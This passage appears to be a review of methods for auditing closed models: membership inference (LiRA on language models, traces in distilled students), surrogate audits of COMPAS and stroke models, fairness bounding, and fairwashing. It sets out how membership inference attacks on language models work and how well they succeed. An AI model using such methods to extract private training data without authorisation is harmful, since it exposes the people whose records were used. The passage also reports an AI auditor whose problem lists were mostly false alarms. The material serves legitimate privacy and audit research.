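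Earlier evaluations had also used the target's own training data, which no outside auditor has, to set the score threshold for a positive result. When Jebreel and Sánchez used only shadow models to set it, a threshold meant to flag 0.001% of non-members flagged 0.033% on average, and the rate varied widely between targets. If 1% of the candidates were members, precision averaged only 67%, even with 256 shadow models.

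The list of flagged items also changed substantially when the researchers repeated the procedure with different random choices. The ranking of items by score was more stable. An auditor could reasonably use the ranking to decide which items to investigate, but a flag on one person's record is poor evidence by itself.

### Results for large language models

LiRA takes an enormous amount of compute to run on language models, whose shadow models are usually called "reference models". In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text. They used 128 for each attack, because using 256 improved the results by only 0.2%. Their largest models had about a billion parameters and each needed about 20 billion training tokens, or about 2.6 trillion for one attack.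 To do the same for a commercial model, an auditor would have to repeat the developer's pre-training 128 times.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Each target model below trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Target's parameters (millions) | AUC |
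|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

The attack did slightly better than guessing on every model. Its advantage showed no steady trend with model size, so these results can't easily be extended to models hundreds of times larger.

Members were much easier to detect when the training data was repeated. In a separate experiment with a 140-million-parameter model, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Members were also easier to detect if they appeared late in training, and longer texts were often easier to detect than shorter ones.

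Earlier studies used simpler tests instead of shadow models, such as checking whether the target's loss on a text was unusually low. Some reported AUCs of around 0.8, higher than Hayes and colleagues achieved with 128 closely matched models after a single pass. But those studies took their members from before the target's training cut-off and their non-members from after it, so a test could separate the two groups by their newer names and events without detecting membership. When researchers compared members and non-members from the same source, simple tests often barely beat guessing. This left it unclear whether the tests were too weak or membership inference couldn't work on language models. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that weak tests were part of the problem, but that even a strong test has limited success after ordinary pre-training.

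Copyright audits also need to distinguish membership in the training data from a model's ability to reproduce a text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated its chance of writing the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to reproduce, the model would have needed more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

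Data from later stages of training can be easier to detect. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 small language models after on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own writing. The teacher also had a reference answer to each prompt. The researchers tried to determine which prompts and reference answers the developer had used.

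The student's loss on the reference answer was almost useless for inferring membership, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56, because the student never trains directly on that answer. Lu and colleagues instead drew eight responses from the target for each candidate. For every token, they compared the target's log-probability with the highest value from any of eight shadow models. A token counted fully towards membership if the target's value was higher, and slightly against it otherwise. This method's average AUC was 0.875.

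The best older methods averaged 0.614 in the main comparison, but 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied them to the same sampled responses. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing text that the student generated.

The researchers also tested a version for interfaces that return only text. It gives the target the beginning of a response and checks whether the target's most likely next token matches the sample's. The AUC averaged 0.75 across the 15 models. This version still requires an interface that lets the auditor supply the start of a response.

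### When shadow models do not resemble the target

All of these methods assume that the shadow models resemble the target in data, architecture and training. In the LiRA example, suppose the target is a better model whose loss is 0.3 lower than the shadow models' on every item, whether or not it trained on that item. The correct averages would then be 0.7 for members and 1.3 for non-members, and a loss of 1.1 would favour non-membership by about 4.5 to 1. The auditor, who knows only the shadow models' averages, would still calculate 20 to 1 in favour of membership. The auditor can look for such a shift by testing items that can't have been in the training data, such as unpublished texts of the same kind and period.

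Small mismatches between the shadow models and the target often do little harm. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models' photographs came from the same source as the target's but didn't overlap with them. In one test, using a smaller or larger network of the same family reduced the share of members found from 5% to 4%. Guessing wrong about how the developer had altered the photographs during training, for example by mirroring them, did more damage than guessing wrong about the architecture or the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. LiRA also performed worse at low false-positive rates when the shadow models' photographs came from a different collection.

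Lu and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained their shadow models on a different set of mathematics problems. The average AUC on the five mathematics targets fell from 0.90 to 0.78, even though the shadow models still had the same starting model, teacher and training settings as the target.

An auditor of a leading closed model faces a much bigger mismatch, because developers rarely disclose their full training data or architecture, and few outsiders could afford to train at the same scale. Hayes and colleagues drew the data for their targets and shadow models from the same pool and matched the architecture and training, so their AUCs of less than 0.7 for ordinary pre-training are probably closer to the best an outside auditor could achieve than to a typical result. The auditor's chances are better if the target is a fine-tuned version of a known open model, since the shadow models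 can start from the same weights.

### Traces of training data in distilled students

An auditor who has distilled a surrogate from the target might also test the surrogate for traces of the target's training data. The surrogate was trained only on the target's answers to other inputs, not on that data. Distilled models can still pick up hidden behavioural traits from such answers, and Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that the answers can also pass on evidence of individual training items.

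The researchers split each of several datasets in two. They trained a teacher on one part and a student on the teacher's probabilities for the other part, then ran LiRA on the student to infer which examples the teacher had trained on. To build the shadow models, they repeated the process, training shadow teachers and distilling a student from each.

On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, but distillation protected some items far more than others and gave many no protection. In the set of small photographs, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the items.

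A teacher model can pass on information about a training image through its predictions on other images. For example, training on a photograph of a red parrot made one teacher rate other reddish images as slightly more bird-like. From its predictions on ten other images, only two of them birds, researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot was in its training set. Traces of the teacher's training items were stronger when the student's inputs included near-duplicates of them, so an auditor looking for a particular item should query the target model with similar ones.

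Jagielski and colleagues' student models learned from full probabilities, which most closed language models don't return. Some evidence suggests that traces of the training data could survive without them. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes a teacher's probabilities almost equivalent to hard labels, the attack found about a quarter as many members as at a temperature of 4. But this test used photographs, and the study's only language models had only four layers each. It is uncertain how much would survive in a surrogate trained on text from a large model.

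A surrogate can't contain more information about the target's training data than the target does, because it learned about that data only through the target's answers. An auditor with good access to the target should therefore test the target directly. The surrogate may be useful if that access has ended and only the saved answers remain. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, attacking the student worked better than analysing the teacher's answers, apparently because training on the answers made the information in them easier to find. The auditor would still need shadow teachers that resemble the target, and so would still have to guess how the developer trained it.

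## The case that a copy can serve as an audit

Auditors often care more about what a closed model does than how it does it. For example, they may want to know whether a patient's predicted risk rises with age, or whether two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same score. The model's inputs and outputs answer such questions completely, but nobody can make sense of a list of several hundred thousand input-output pairs. A surrogate that predicts the model's outputs well and is simple enough to read turns that list into a usable description.

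Everything in the description is also a prediction about the target, so the auditor can test it. If the surrogate's risk score jumps at age 70, the auditor can send the target two otherwise identical patients aged 69 and 71 and see whether their scores differ. A few queries can then expose a mistake in the surrogate before it leads to a false accusation. Access to the weights wouldn't remove the need for this work, since a person can't tell what function the weights compute by reading them.

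A readable surrogate may also expose problems the auditor never thought to look for. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Distill-and-Compare* against audits that test only one or two protected characteristics chosen in advance.

However, although the auditor can catch false alarms by querying the target again, if the surrogate fails to reproduce one of the target's flaws, the auditor has no finding to check. The audit can only be as thorough as the surrogate, and some targets are far easier than others to capture in a readable model.

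### Comparing a risk score with real outcomes

Distill-and-Compare is an audit for people who can't query the target. The auditor has only a table of past cases, with each person's details, the target's score and what later happened. The news organisation ProPublica had such a table for COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It got the data through a public records request to Broward County in the US, which used the score.

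The auditor trains two models on this table. The first, the mimic, learns to predict the target's scores, by minimising the average squared difference between score and prediction. The second, the outcome model, learns to predict what actually happened to the same people from the same inputs, and never sees the scores. Both models have this form:

prediction = *h*₀ + Σ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

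Each *h*ᵢ is a curve for one input, such as age, and shows how much each value of that input raises or lowers the prediction. Each *h*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. The auditor can plot every curve and subtract one model's curve from the other's to compare them. If the mimic's age curve is higher than the outcome model's at 75, the target rates 75-year-olds as riskier than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues trained both models many times on different parts of the data to see which differences were larger than chance would produce.

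The two models have the same form and use the same inputs for the same people, so simplification should distort both in much the same way. Any remaining difference between the models should reflect a real difference between scores and outcomes, provided the two are on the same scale, which they often aren't. For example, the Chicago police used a score to predict involvement in shootings, but the actual risk barely changed for scores below 350 and rose sharply above that. The researchers corrected for this by fitting a curve that converts scores into log-odds, then training the mimic on the converted scores.

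The method also includes a test for inputs missing from the auditor's table. Suppose a score uses unstable housing, which does predict reoffending, but the table doesn't record it. The mimic will then underestimate the scores of people with unstable housing, and the outcome model will underestimate how often they reoffend. A positive correlation between the two models' errors is therefore a sign that an input is missing. The test can't detect an input that affects the score but doesn't predict the outcome, because leaving it out increases only the mimic's errors. An arbitrary or discriminatory input could easily be of this kind.

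Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for deciding whether someone stopped by New York police was likely to have a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops, each with 40 recorded inputs, the mimic recovered the values 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a zero. The other was the Chicago score, for which the police had released 16 inputs and said the score used only eight. The mimic gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused inputs, so they contained useful information that the score did not use.

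The researchers include race in the mimic even if the target doesn't use it. A flat race curve wouldn't rule out racial bias, though they suggest it would indicate there is none. If a score depends on postcode and the table includes postcodes, the mimic's postcode curve can account for the whole effect and leave the race curve flat, even though one race gets higher scores on average.

For COMPAS, the mimic and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of previous offences, and on the effect of age between 20 and 70. They differed elsewhere:

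- The mimic rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, whereas the outcome model rated the youngest defendants as the highest risk.
- The mimic put African Americans at higher risk, and white defendants at lower risk, than the outcomes warranted.
- The mimic put women at higher risk, and men at lower risk, than the outcomes warranted.

Some of these differences rest on little data. Only 3% of the people in the table were between 18 and 20, and 19% were women. Past discrimination may have biased the outcomes, in which case the gap for African Americans would understate the problem.

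A bigger difficulty is that the mimic didn't predict COMPAS well. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) of each mimic.

| Score | Scale | Typical error | Signs of missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 to 10 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Lending Club | 2 to 36 | 2.5 | No |
| Chicago police | 0 to 500 | 16.5 | Very few |
| New York weapon formula | 0 to 5 | 0.0 | No |

No other type of model did better on COMPAS, including random forests, which are more flexible but harder to interpret. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. The mimic therefore probably lacked inputs rather than training examples, and the missing-input test supports this, with a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13. Critics have objected to conclusions drawn from surrogates of COMPAS, and an error this large strongly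 supports their objection. A difference between the mimic and the outcomes may reflect a real property of COMPAS or an input the mimic didn't have.

In the audit of Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. The mimic showed the same pattern but much more weakly, which could mean that Lending Club was slow to adjust its ratings. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause of any difference without further tests. An auditor who can't query the target can't run those tests, so Distill-and-Compare lacks the direct check on the target that makes the case for surrogates most convincing.

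### Planted flaws in stroke models

Liu and Yang tested an auditor who could send as many queries as it liked, on models whose faults were known in advance. They used records of 19,435 patients from the International Stroke Trial, which ran in the 1990s, and trained models to predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model like Tan and colleagues'), a set of gradient-boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They then made three copies of each of these eight models and planted one flaw in each copy:

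- In one copy, the model underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as women with a loss of half their visual field, by 1 in log-odds. A true prediction of 50% would become 27%.
- In another, an established risk factor worked backwards, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
- In the third, the risk rose or fell by 1 in log-odds at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

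The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It wasn't told which of the 32 models had flaws, and its only tool was a calculator that ran its code and returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients the auditor made up. It audited each model three times, typically in 16 minutes. Each audit had to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected medical relationships, all in a form a program could check. Before the first run, Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers.

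GPT-6 Astra's surrogates, with a median of 128 terms, had a mean R-squared of 0.976, against 0.959 for the simpler 42-term surrogates that the researchers fitted themselves for comparison. Fidelity varied with the kind of model.

| Kind of model | R-squared, GPT-6 Astra | R-squared, simpler surrogate | Average gap in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
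| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 |

The gap for neural networks is the difference between a risk of 50% and one of about 57%. That is small compared with the planted flaws, but it could hide a subtler flaw. The longer surrogates are also harder to read, which weakens the claim that a surrogate makes a model readable. Liu and Yang describe them as testable descriptions rather than accounts a doctor could take in at a glance.

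GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes in 24 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. It searched for groups defined by up to three conditions, checked the direction of established risk factors and looked for the largest jump in the effect of each continuous input. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it the list of risk factors. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also defined the three kinds of flaw it should report. Neither result shows how well a query-only audit would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described.

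Liu and Yang expected at most 10% of the reported problems that a program could check to be false alarms, but 655 of the 1,089 (60%) failed the check. A reported jump passed, for example, if the model's average prediction changed by at least 0.25 in log-odds at that point, roughly the difference between 50% and 56%. Of the failures, 412 described something real but smaller than the threshold, and another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, weren't found in the model.

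Most of the small effects came from decision trees and boosting machines, whose predictions move in steps. GPT-6 Astra measured these steps correctly, but few of them would matter to a doctor. It also reported problems in 21 of its 24 audits of unflawed models. In those audits, the first problem on the list passed the check 6 times and was absent from the model 11 times. The order of the list is a good guide when a serious flaw exists, but an auditor doesn't know in advance whether one does. Checking each report on the target is therefore essential. This requires only more queries, not patient records.

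Checking a claim about the model is different from checking a claim about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Much of what the models had learned was noise, and an accurate description of a model includes its noise. This makes the descriptions less useful for discovering new medicine, but an auditor wants them to include the model's mistakes.

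Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two unflawed neural networks. Its surrogates had a mean R-squared of 0.951, compared with 0.947 for the same networks through queries alone. In an earlier study of simulated networks, they had found that a language model needed a way to run calculations but gained nothing from seeing the weights. The GPT-6 Astra result is the most direct evidence that queries can replace white-box access, but it comes from six runs on networks with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Because those networks had no planted flaws, the result concerns only fidelity, not whether the weights would have helped to find a flaw.

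The conditions were unusually favourable in other ways. The target had only 25 inputs, and the auditor knew what each of them meant. Every query returned log-odds with no rounding or randomness. Queries were free, and each request could include any number of patients. All the planted flaws were large. GPT-6 Astra could also query the target directly throughout the audit, so it's unclear how much the surrogates helped it find the flaws, and the study is stronger evidence for auditing by query than for auditing by reading a copy.

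### Measuring unfairness with surrogates

Some audits need only a single number, such as how much worse a model performs for one group than for another. A surrogate can help even if it isn't a good copy. *Audit Me If You Can* proposes BAFA, which uses surrogates to bound the number instead of estimating it directly.

For a model that detects toxic comments, AUC measures how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. The auditor wants to know the AUC for comments about one group minus the AUC for comments about another, and needs a set of comments with known labels and groups. After each batch of queries, BAFA looks for two surrogates that both reproduce the target's answers so far to within 0.01, one with the largest possible difference in AUC and one with the smallest. The true difference should lie between these two values. BAFA then queries the target on the comments where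 the two surrogates disagree most, since those answers are likely to rule out one of them.

*Audit Me If You Can* reports tests of BAFA on two models. The first was HateBERT, which the researchers had trained to be unfair, with a difference in AUC of about 0.14. BAFA estimated the difference to within 0.02 after 144 queries on average, whereas ordinary sampling balanced by group and label needed 5,956. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to recognise professors from short biographies of men and women. BAFA needed 340 queries, and sampling needed 1,748.

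The second result is less useful than it looks because the difference in AUC for GPT-4.1-mini was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the unfairness itself. The true value also fell outside BAFA's limits more often than it did for HateBERT. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between GPT-4.1-mini and the small BERT models used as surrogates, and advise treating the limits in such cases as a working guide rather than a guarantee. The method saves queries but needs a lot of computing, around four to six hours on a graphics processor per audit.

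The researchers separately tried to distil HateBERT, which took 500 to 750 queries. After a few hundred queries, the student's scores for individual comments matched HateBERT's well, but its estimate of the difference in AUC between groups often had the right sign and was badly wrong in size. Small errors on individual comments can distort that difference when they fall unevenly on the groups. An auditor should therefore test a surrogate on the quantity that will appear in the audit report.

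Ajarra and Basu argue against reconstructing the whole model, but they provide some of the best evidence that reconstruction can work. In one test, they audited a linear classifier that they had trained on the COMPAS data. Reconstruction identified the classifier exactly and so measured its unfairness without error, while their alternative, which only compares groups, was off by 0.019. But reconstruction can be exact only if the true model is among the candidates the auditor considers.

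A surrogate audit also depends on honest answers. Ajarra and Basu simulated an owner who falsified each response with a probability of up to 40% to hide unfairness. The reconstruction method's error rose from 0 to 0.074, and the owner hid the unfairness 20% of the time. A version of their own method that asks several similar questions and takes the most common answer had an error of only 0.021, and the owner never succeeded in five runs. Repetition could protect a surrogate audit in the same way as long as false answers remain a minority, though it would require more queries.

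### Cheaper models as stand-ins for language models

Language models are much harder to describe than stroke models because they accept any text as input. No readable surrogate could cover everything a language model does, so researchers have built surrogates for one input or one task at a time.

LIME is the usual tool for explaining a model's answer to a single input. It removes random words from the input, records how the model's answers change, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the answers from the words that remain. The weights indicate which words mattered. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes about 1,000 queries to explain one answer. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way would cost more than $100. They propose running LIME on a cheaper model and using the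 result to explain the expensive one. They don't train the cheaper model on the expensive model's answers, but rely on the observation that language models tend to behave alike.

The auditor uses two checks to decide whether a cheap model is good enough. For each task, the auditor first explains up to 50 sample inputs using both models and measures how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's answers when words are missing from the input. The cheap model passes if the auditor can be 95% confident that its explanations are, on average, at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's. Then, for each new input, the auditor compares the two models' answers and, if they differ, pays for an explanation from the expensive model.

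In tests with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B as a surrogate for GPT-4o, explanations derived from Qwen predicted GPT-4o's answers on film-review sentiment almost as well as explanations derived from GPT-4o itself (89.6% against 91.7%). The gap was wider on multiple-choice exam questions (80.8% against 88.0%) and short factual answers (89.4% against 97.7%). Using cheap models cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by an average of 90.5% across the tasks.

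These percentages can make an explanation look better than it is. If removing a few words rarely changes the answer, a rule that always predicts the original answer will also score well. The percentages also don't compare the two models' attributions directly, which would be a stricter test.

A more convincing test measured the effect on GPT-4o itself. The researchers added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples that the explanations marked as harmful. On questions about everyday physics, accuracy recovered to 90.7% with the cheap model's explanations and 91.5% with GPT-4o's own, but only to 79.6% when they removed examples at random. Results on two other tasks were similar, though random removal did better, at 87% to 88%.

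The second check prevents the auditor from explaining an answer with a model that would have answered differently. But if the target makes a mistake that the cheap model doesn't, the two answers differ, and the auditor has to go back to querying the target. The savings therefore come mostly from cases where the target behaves like other models, and an auditor may be more interested in cases where it doesn't.

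### Explaining a text classifier by example

In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) train a surrogate for a whole classification task, such as deciding whether a hotel review is positive. Their method, ProtoSurE, explains each decision by comparing sentences in the text with typical sentences, called prototypes.

ProtoSurE splits the text into sentences and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar each sentence is to every prototype. To score a category, it multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight for that category and adds up the results. In the paper's example, the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. Two other sentences, about staff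 and breakfast, add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive score is about 2.0 and the negative score is 0.45, so the surrogate predicts that the target will call the review positive.

The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of similar sentences, and training adjusts them along with the weights so that the surrogate reproduces the target's labels. Extra loss terms keep the prototypes different from one another and close to real sentences. The auditor can read each prototype by looking up the nearest training sentence.

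Wei and colleagues report that the surrogates agreed with four open language models on an average of 89.6% of texts across four datasets. Agreement ranged from about 70% for Llama-3.2-3B on sorting encyclopedia entries to nearly 99% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews. Few examples were necessary, since a surrogate of Llama-3.1-8B reached 96.5% agreement with 128 hotel reviews and 98.4% with 1,024.

Most hotel reviews are plainly positive or negative, so measuring how much of this agreement comes from copying would require a control model, like the one in Jagielski and colleagues' Instagram experiment.

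The main tests also used the target's gradients, which a black-box auditor wouldn't have, to identify the words that the target relied on. ProtoSurE gave those words more weight. Without the gradients, average agreement with Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets fell only from 91.9% to 91.1%.

The one test on a closed model was less encouraging. Wei and colleagues applied ProtoSurE to GPT-4o-mini's judgements of hotel reviews, and it beat three other explanation methods on every measure. One measure was how far the target's confidence fell when the sentences that the explanation marked as important were removed. On the same kind of review, confidence fell by 0.141 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.005 for GPT-4o-mini. Perhaps the remaining sentences were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach the same answer with the same confidence. Either way, the test provides little support for using these explanations to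 audit closed models.

### Uncovering medical assumptions

A surrogate can be much simpler if the auditor restricts a language model to a question with numerical inputs. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for heart disease, stroke, kidney function and lung function. The targets were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2023 or 2024, so the findings may not apply to current models.

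For each question, the researchers generated 20,000 imaginary patients, with measurements that ranged well beyond normal. They described each patient in a sentence or two, asked the language model for an estimate, and fitted a regression to the answers. Unlike real patients, imaginary ones raise no privacy concerns, and the auditor can vary each characteristic independently, so that race, for instance, isn't correlated with age or illness.

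The kidney test has the clearest result. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, a practice that medical societies have since abandoned as scientifically unfounded. Han and colleagues gave their surrogate the same form:

estimate = constant × creatinine factor × age factor × sex factor × race factor

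Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which linear regression can fit. The race factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, close to that of the old equation. It was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With Claude's factor, an estimate of 50 for a white patient would be about 61 for an otherwise identical Black patient. Such an overestimate can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease.

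The surrogates for heart disease are less reliable. They estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease as a weighted sum of 20 risk factors, and account for 68.3% to 87.6% of the variation in the language models' answers. A weighted sum is a poor fit for this task because it can give a negative risk. The published coefficients for GPT-4 give a risk of about −6% for a healthy 40-year-old man who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 120/80 and normal blood tests. GPT-4 itself is very unlikely to give a negative risk, so the surrogate is wrong about GPT-4 for this patient.

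Small coefficients in such a surrogate are not very reliable. Han and colleagues highlight that Gemini's predicted risk falls slightly as uric acid rises, contrary to medical evidence. The fall is 0.046 percentage points per unit, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.071. But the regression includes ten answers to every prompt, and the researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum. If the ten answers were nearly identical, they carry about as much information as one, so the interval should be roughly three times as wide and include zero.

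Han and colleagues validated the heart-disease surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The GPT-4 surrogate ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard medical calculators. This test measures accuracy rather than fidelity, because it compares the surrogate's predictions with what happened to the participants, not with GPT-4's answers. The researchers argue, however, that a surrogate with poor predictions would be a failed approximation.

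They also count it as an advantage that the surrogates' estimates vary smoothly, whereas the language models' own estimates cluster around particular values. This may be an advantage for a doctor who wants a better calculator, but the clustering is part of the behaviour an auditor is examining, so a surrogate that removes it hides a defect.

The race factors are easier to defend than the heart-disease coefficients because they are large and an auditor can check them without the surrogate. The auditor only has to describe the same kidney patient to the audited system twice, changing nothing but race, and compare the answers.

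## The case that a copy cannot replace access to the model

A surrogate can predict a model's answers well and still mislead an auditor about how the model reaches them. To avoid this problem, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants courts and hospitals to use models simple enough for people to understand. Casper and colleagues accept that complex models are in use and want auditors to have access to them.

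### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Rudin argues that a surrogate that agrees with the target on 90% of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10%, so nobody can fully trust its explanation of any one decision. She considers some error unavoidable, because a completely faithful surrogate would be the same function as the target, and the target would then be unnecessary.

This argument is weaker for models that are secret but simple. Such a model can have an exact, readable copy, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for logistic regression. An auditor who can query the target can also check whether the surrogate gives the same answer as the target in a particular case.

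Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can match a model's answers without using the same information. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the US data she has studied, a surrogate could predict such a model's answers fairly well from race alone. The surrogate would correctly describe a pattern in the answers but misstate how the model calculated them. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

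Suppose a lender approves only homeowners. In the auditor's records, 95% of homeowners are married and 95% of other applicants are not. A surrogate that uses only marital status will agree with the lender's model on 95% of the records, and the auditor may wrongly accuse the lender of favouring married people. If the auditor instead invents applicants and varies the two characteristics independently, agreement falls to 50%, which reveals the mistake.

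The objection therefore applies mostly to surrogates fitted to records of past cases. Auditors who write their own queries can break up the correlations, as Han and colleagues did with imaginary patients, but only for characteristics they think to vary. A language model accepts any text, so nobody has a complete list of these characteristics.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) criticize ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica had fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that being African American raised a defendant's score even after accounting for age, criminal history and sex. They point out that the regression assumed a linear effect of age. If the effect is not linear, the regression can attribute part of it to race, because the African American defendants in the data were younger on average.

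To isolate the effect of age, the researchers looked at the lowest COMPAS scores at each age. These mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, so age presumably accounted for nearly all of the score. The lowest scores fell by 0.056 points per year of age until 33, by 0.032 until 50 and by 0.021 after that, although COMPAS's documentation describes a straight line. The researchers subtracted this curve from everyone's score and used a random forest to predict the remainder. Its typical error was 0.524 with race among its inputs and 0.533 without. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS probably depends on race weakly at most.

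Rudin and colleagues also reject analyses based on additive models, the kind that Tan and colleagues used in Distill-and-Compare. Although an additive model can fit a curve, it can't make up for missing variables. COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire items, and the public data included none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. If older people answer those questions differently, the surrogate's age curve will include part of the effect of their answers.

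Their own reconstruction has a similar weakness. It assumes, for example, that for most ages, at least one defendant had the least risky answers to every question, including the questions missing from the data. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. Two teams reached conflicting conclusions about race from largely the same records, and neither could establish which was right without the formula.

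### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

When many surrogates match a target about equally well, a dishonest company can publish the most flattering one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title term to mean creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a group of people complaining about a model's decisions and a company responding with a readable surrogate as its explanation.

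Their program, LaundryML, records the target's decision about each person in the group. It then searches for a list of if-then rules that minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the target give different decisions. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Raising β gives more weight to apparent fairness and less to fidelity in the search, and λ penalises long lists. After finding the best list, the program bans one of its conditions and searches again, which gives a different list. Each run produced 50 candidates.

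The researchers tested LaundryML on two random forests, one that predicts high income and one that predicts reoffending. They picked the candidate with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as the target.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Target's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
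| Reoffending | Racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditor might well reject a surrogate that, like the second one, is wrong about a quarter of the cases. Later results were harder to dismiss. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) made logistic-regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as their targets by four measures. Fidelity exceeded 92% for income, 96% for responses to bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit-card default. The credit-card figure means little, because the targets' own gap between men and women was at most 4 percentage points on any of the measures. Fidelity was low for reoffending, but honest surrogates did only slightly better, so a low figure wouldn't have revealed the manipulation.

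Fidelity is a poor safeguard because a surrogate can match nearly all of the target's decisions and still understate the gap between groups. Suppose 30% of loan applicants are women, and the target approves 20% of the women and 40% of the men. A surrogate could approve everyone the target approves, plus another 10% of all the women. The gap in approval rates would fall from 20 percentage points to 10, but only 3% of all decisions would change, so the surrogate's fidelity would be 97%.

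Testing the surrogate on new people doesn't reliably expose the manipulation either. In the 2021 experiments, surrogates had similar fidelity and apparent fairness on people they had been fitted to and people they hadn't. Some also closely matched models they weren't designed for. One surrogate, built to make a neural network look fair, agreed with that network on 95% of cases and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore replace its model and keep the same misleading explanation.

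A simple defence against fairwashing is to calculate the approval gap from the target's own decisions, since fairwashing works on people who see only the surrogate. The risk of fairwashing is a good reason to reject a surrogate supplied by the developer, but a much weaker reason to reject one that an auditor uses alongside queries to the target.

### Hiding a rule in a decision tree

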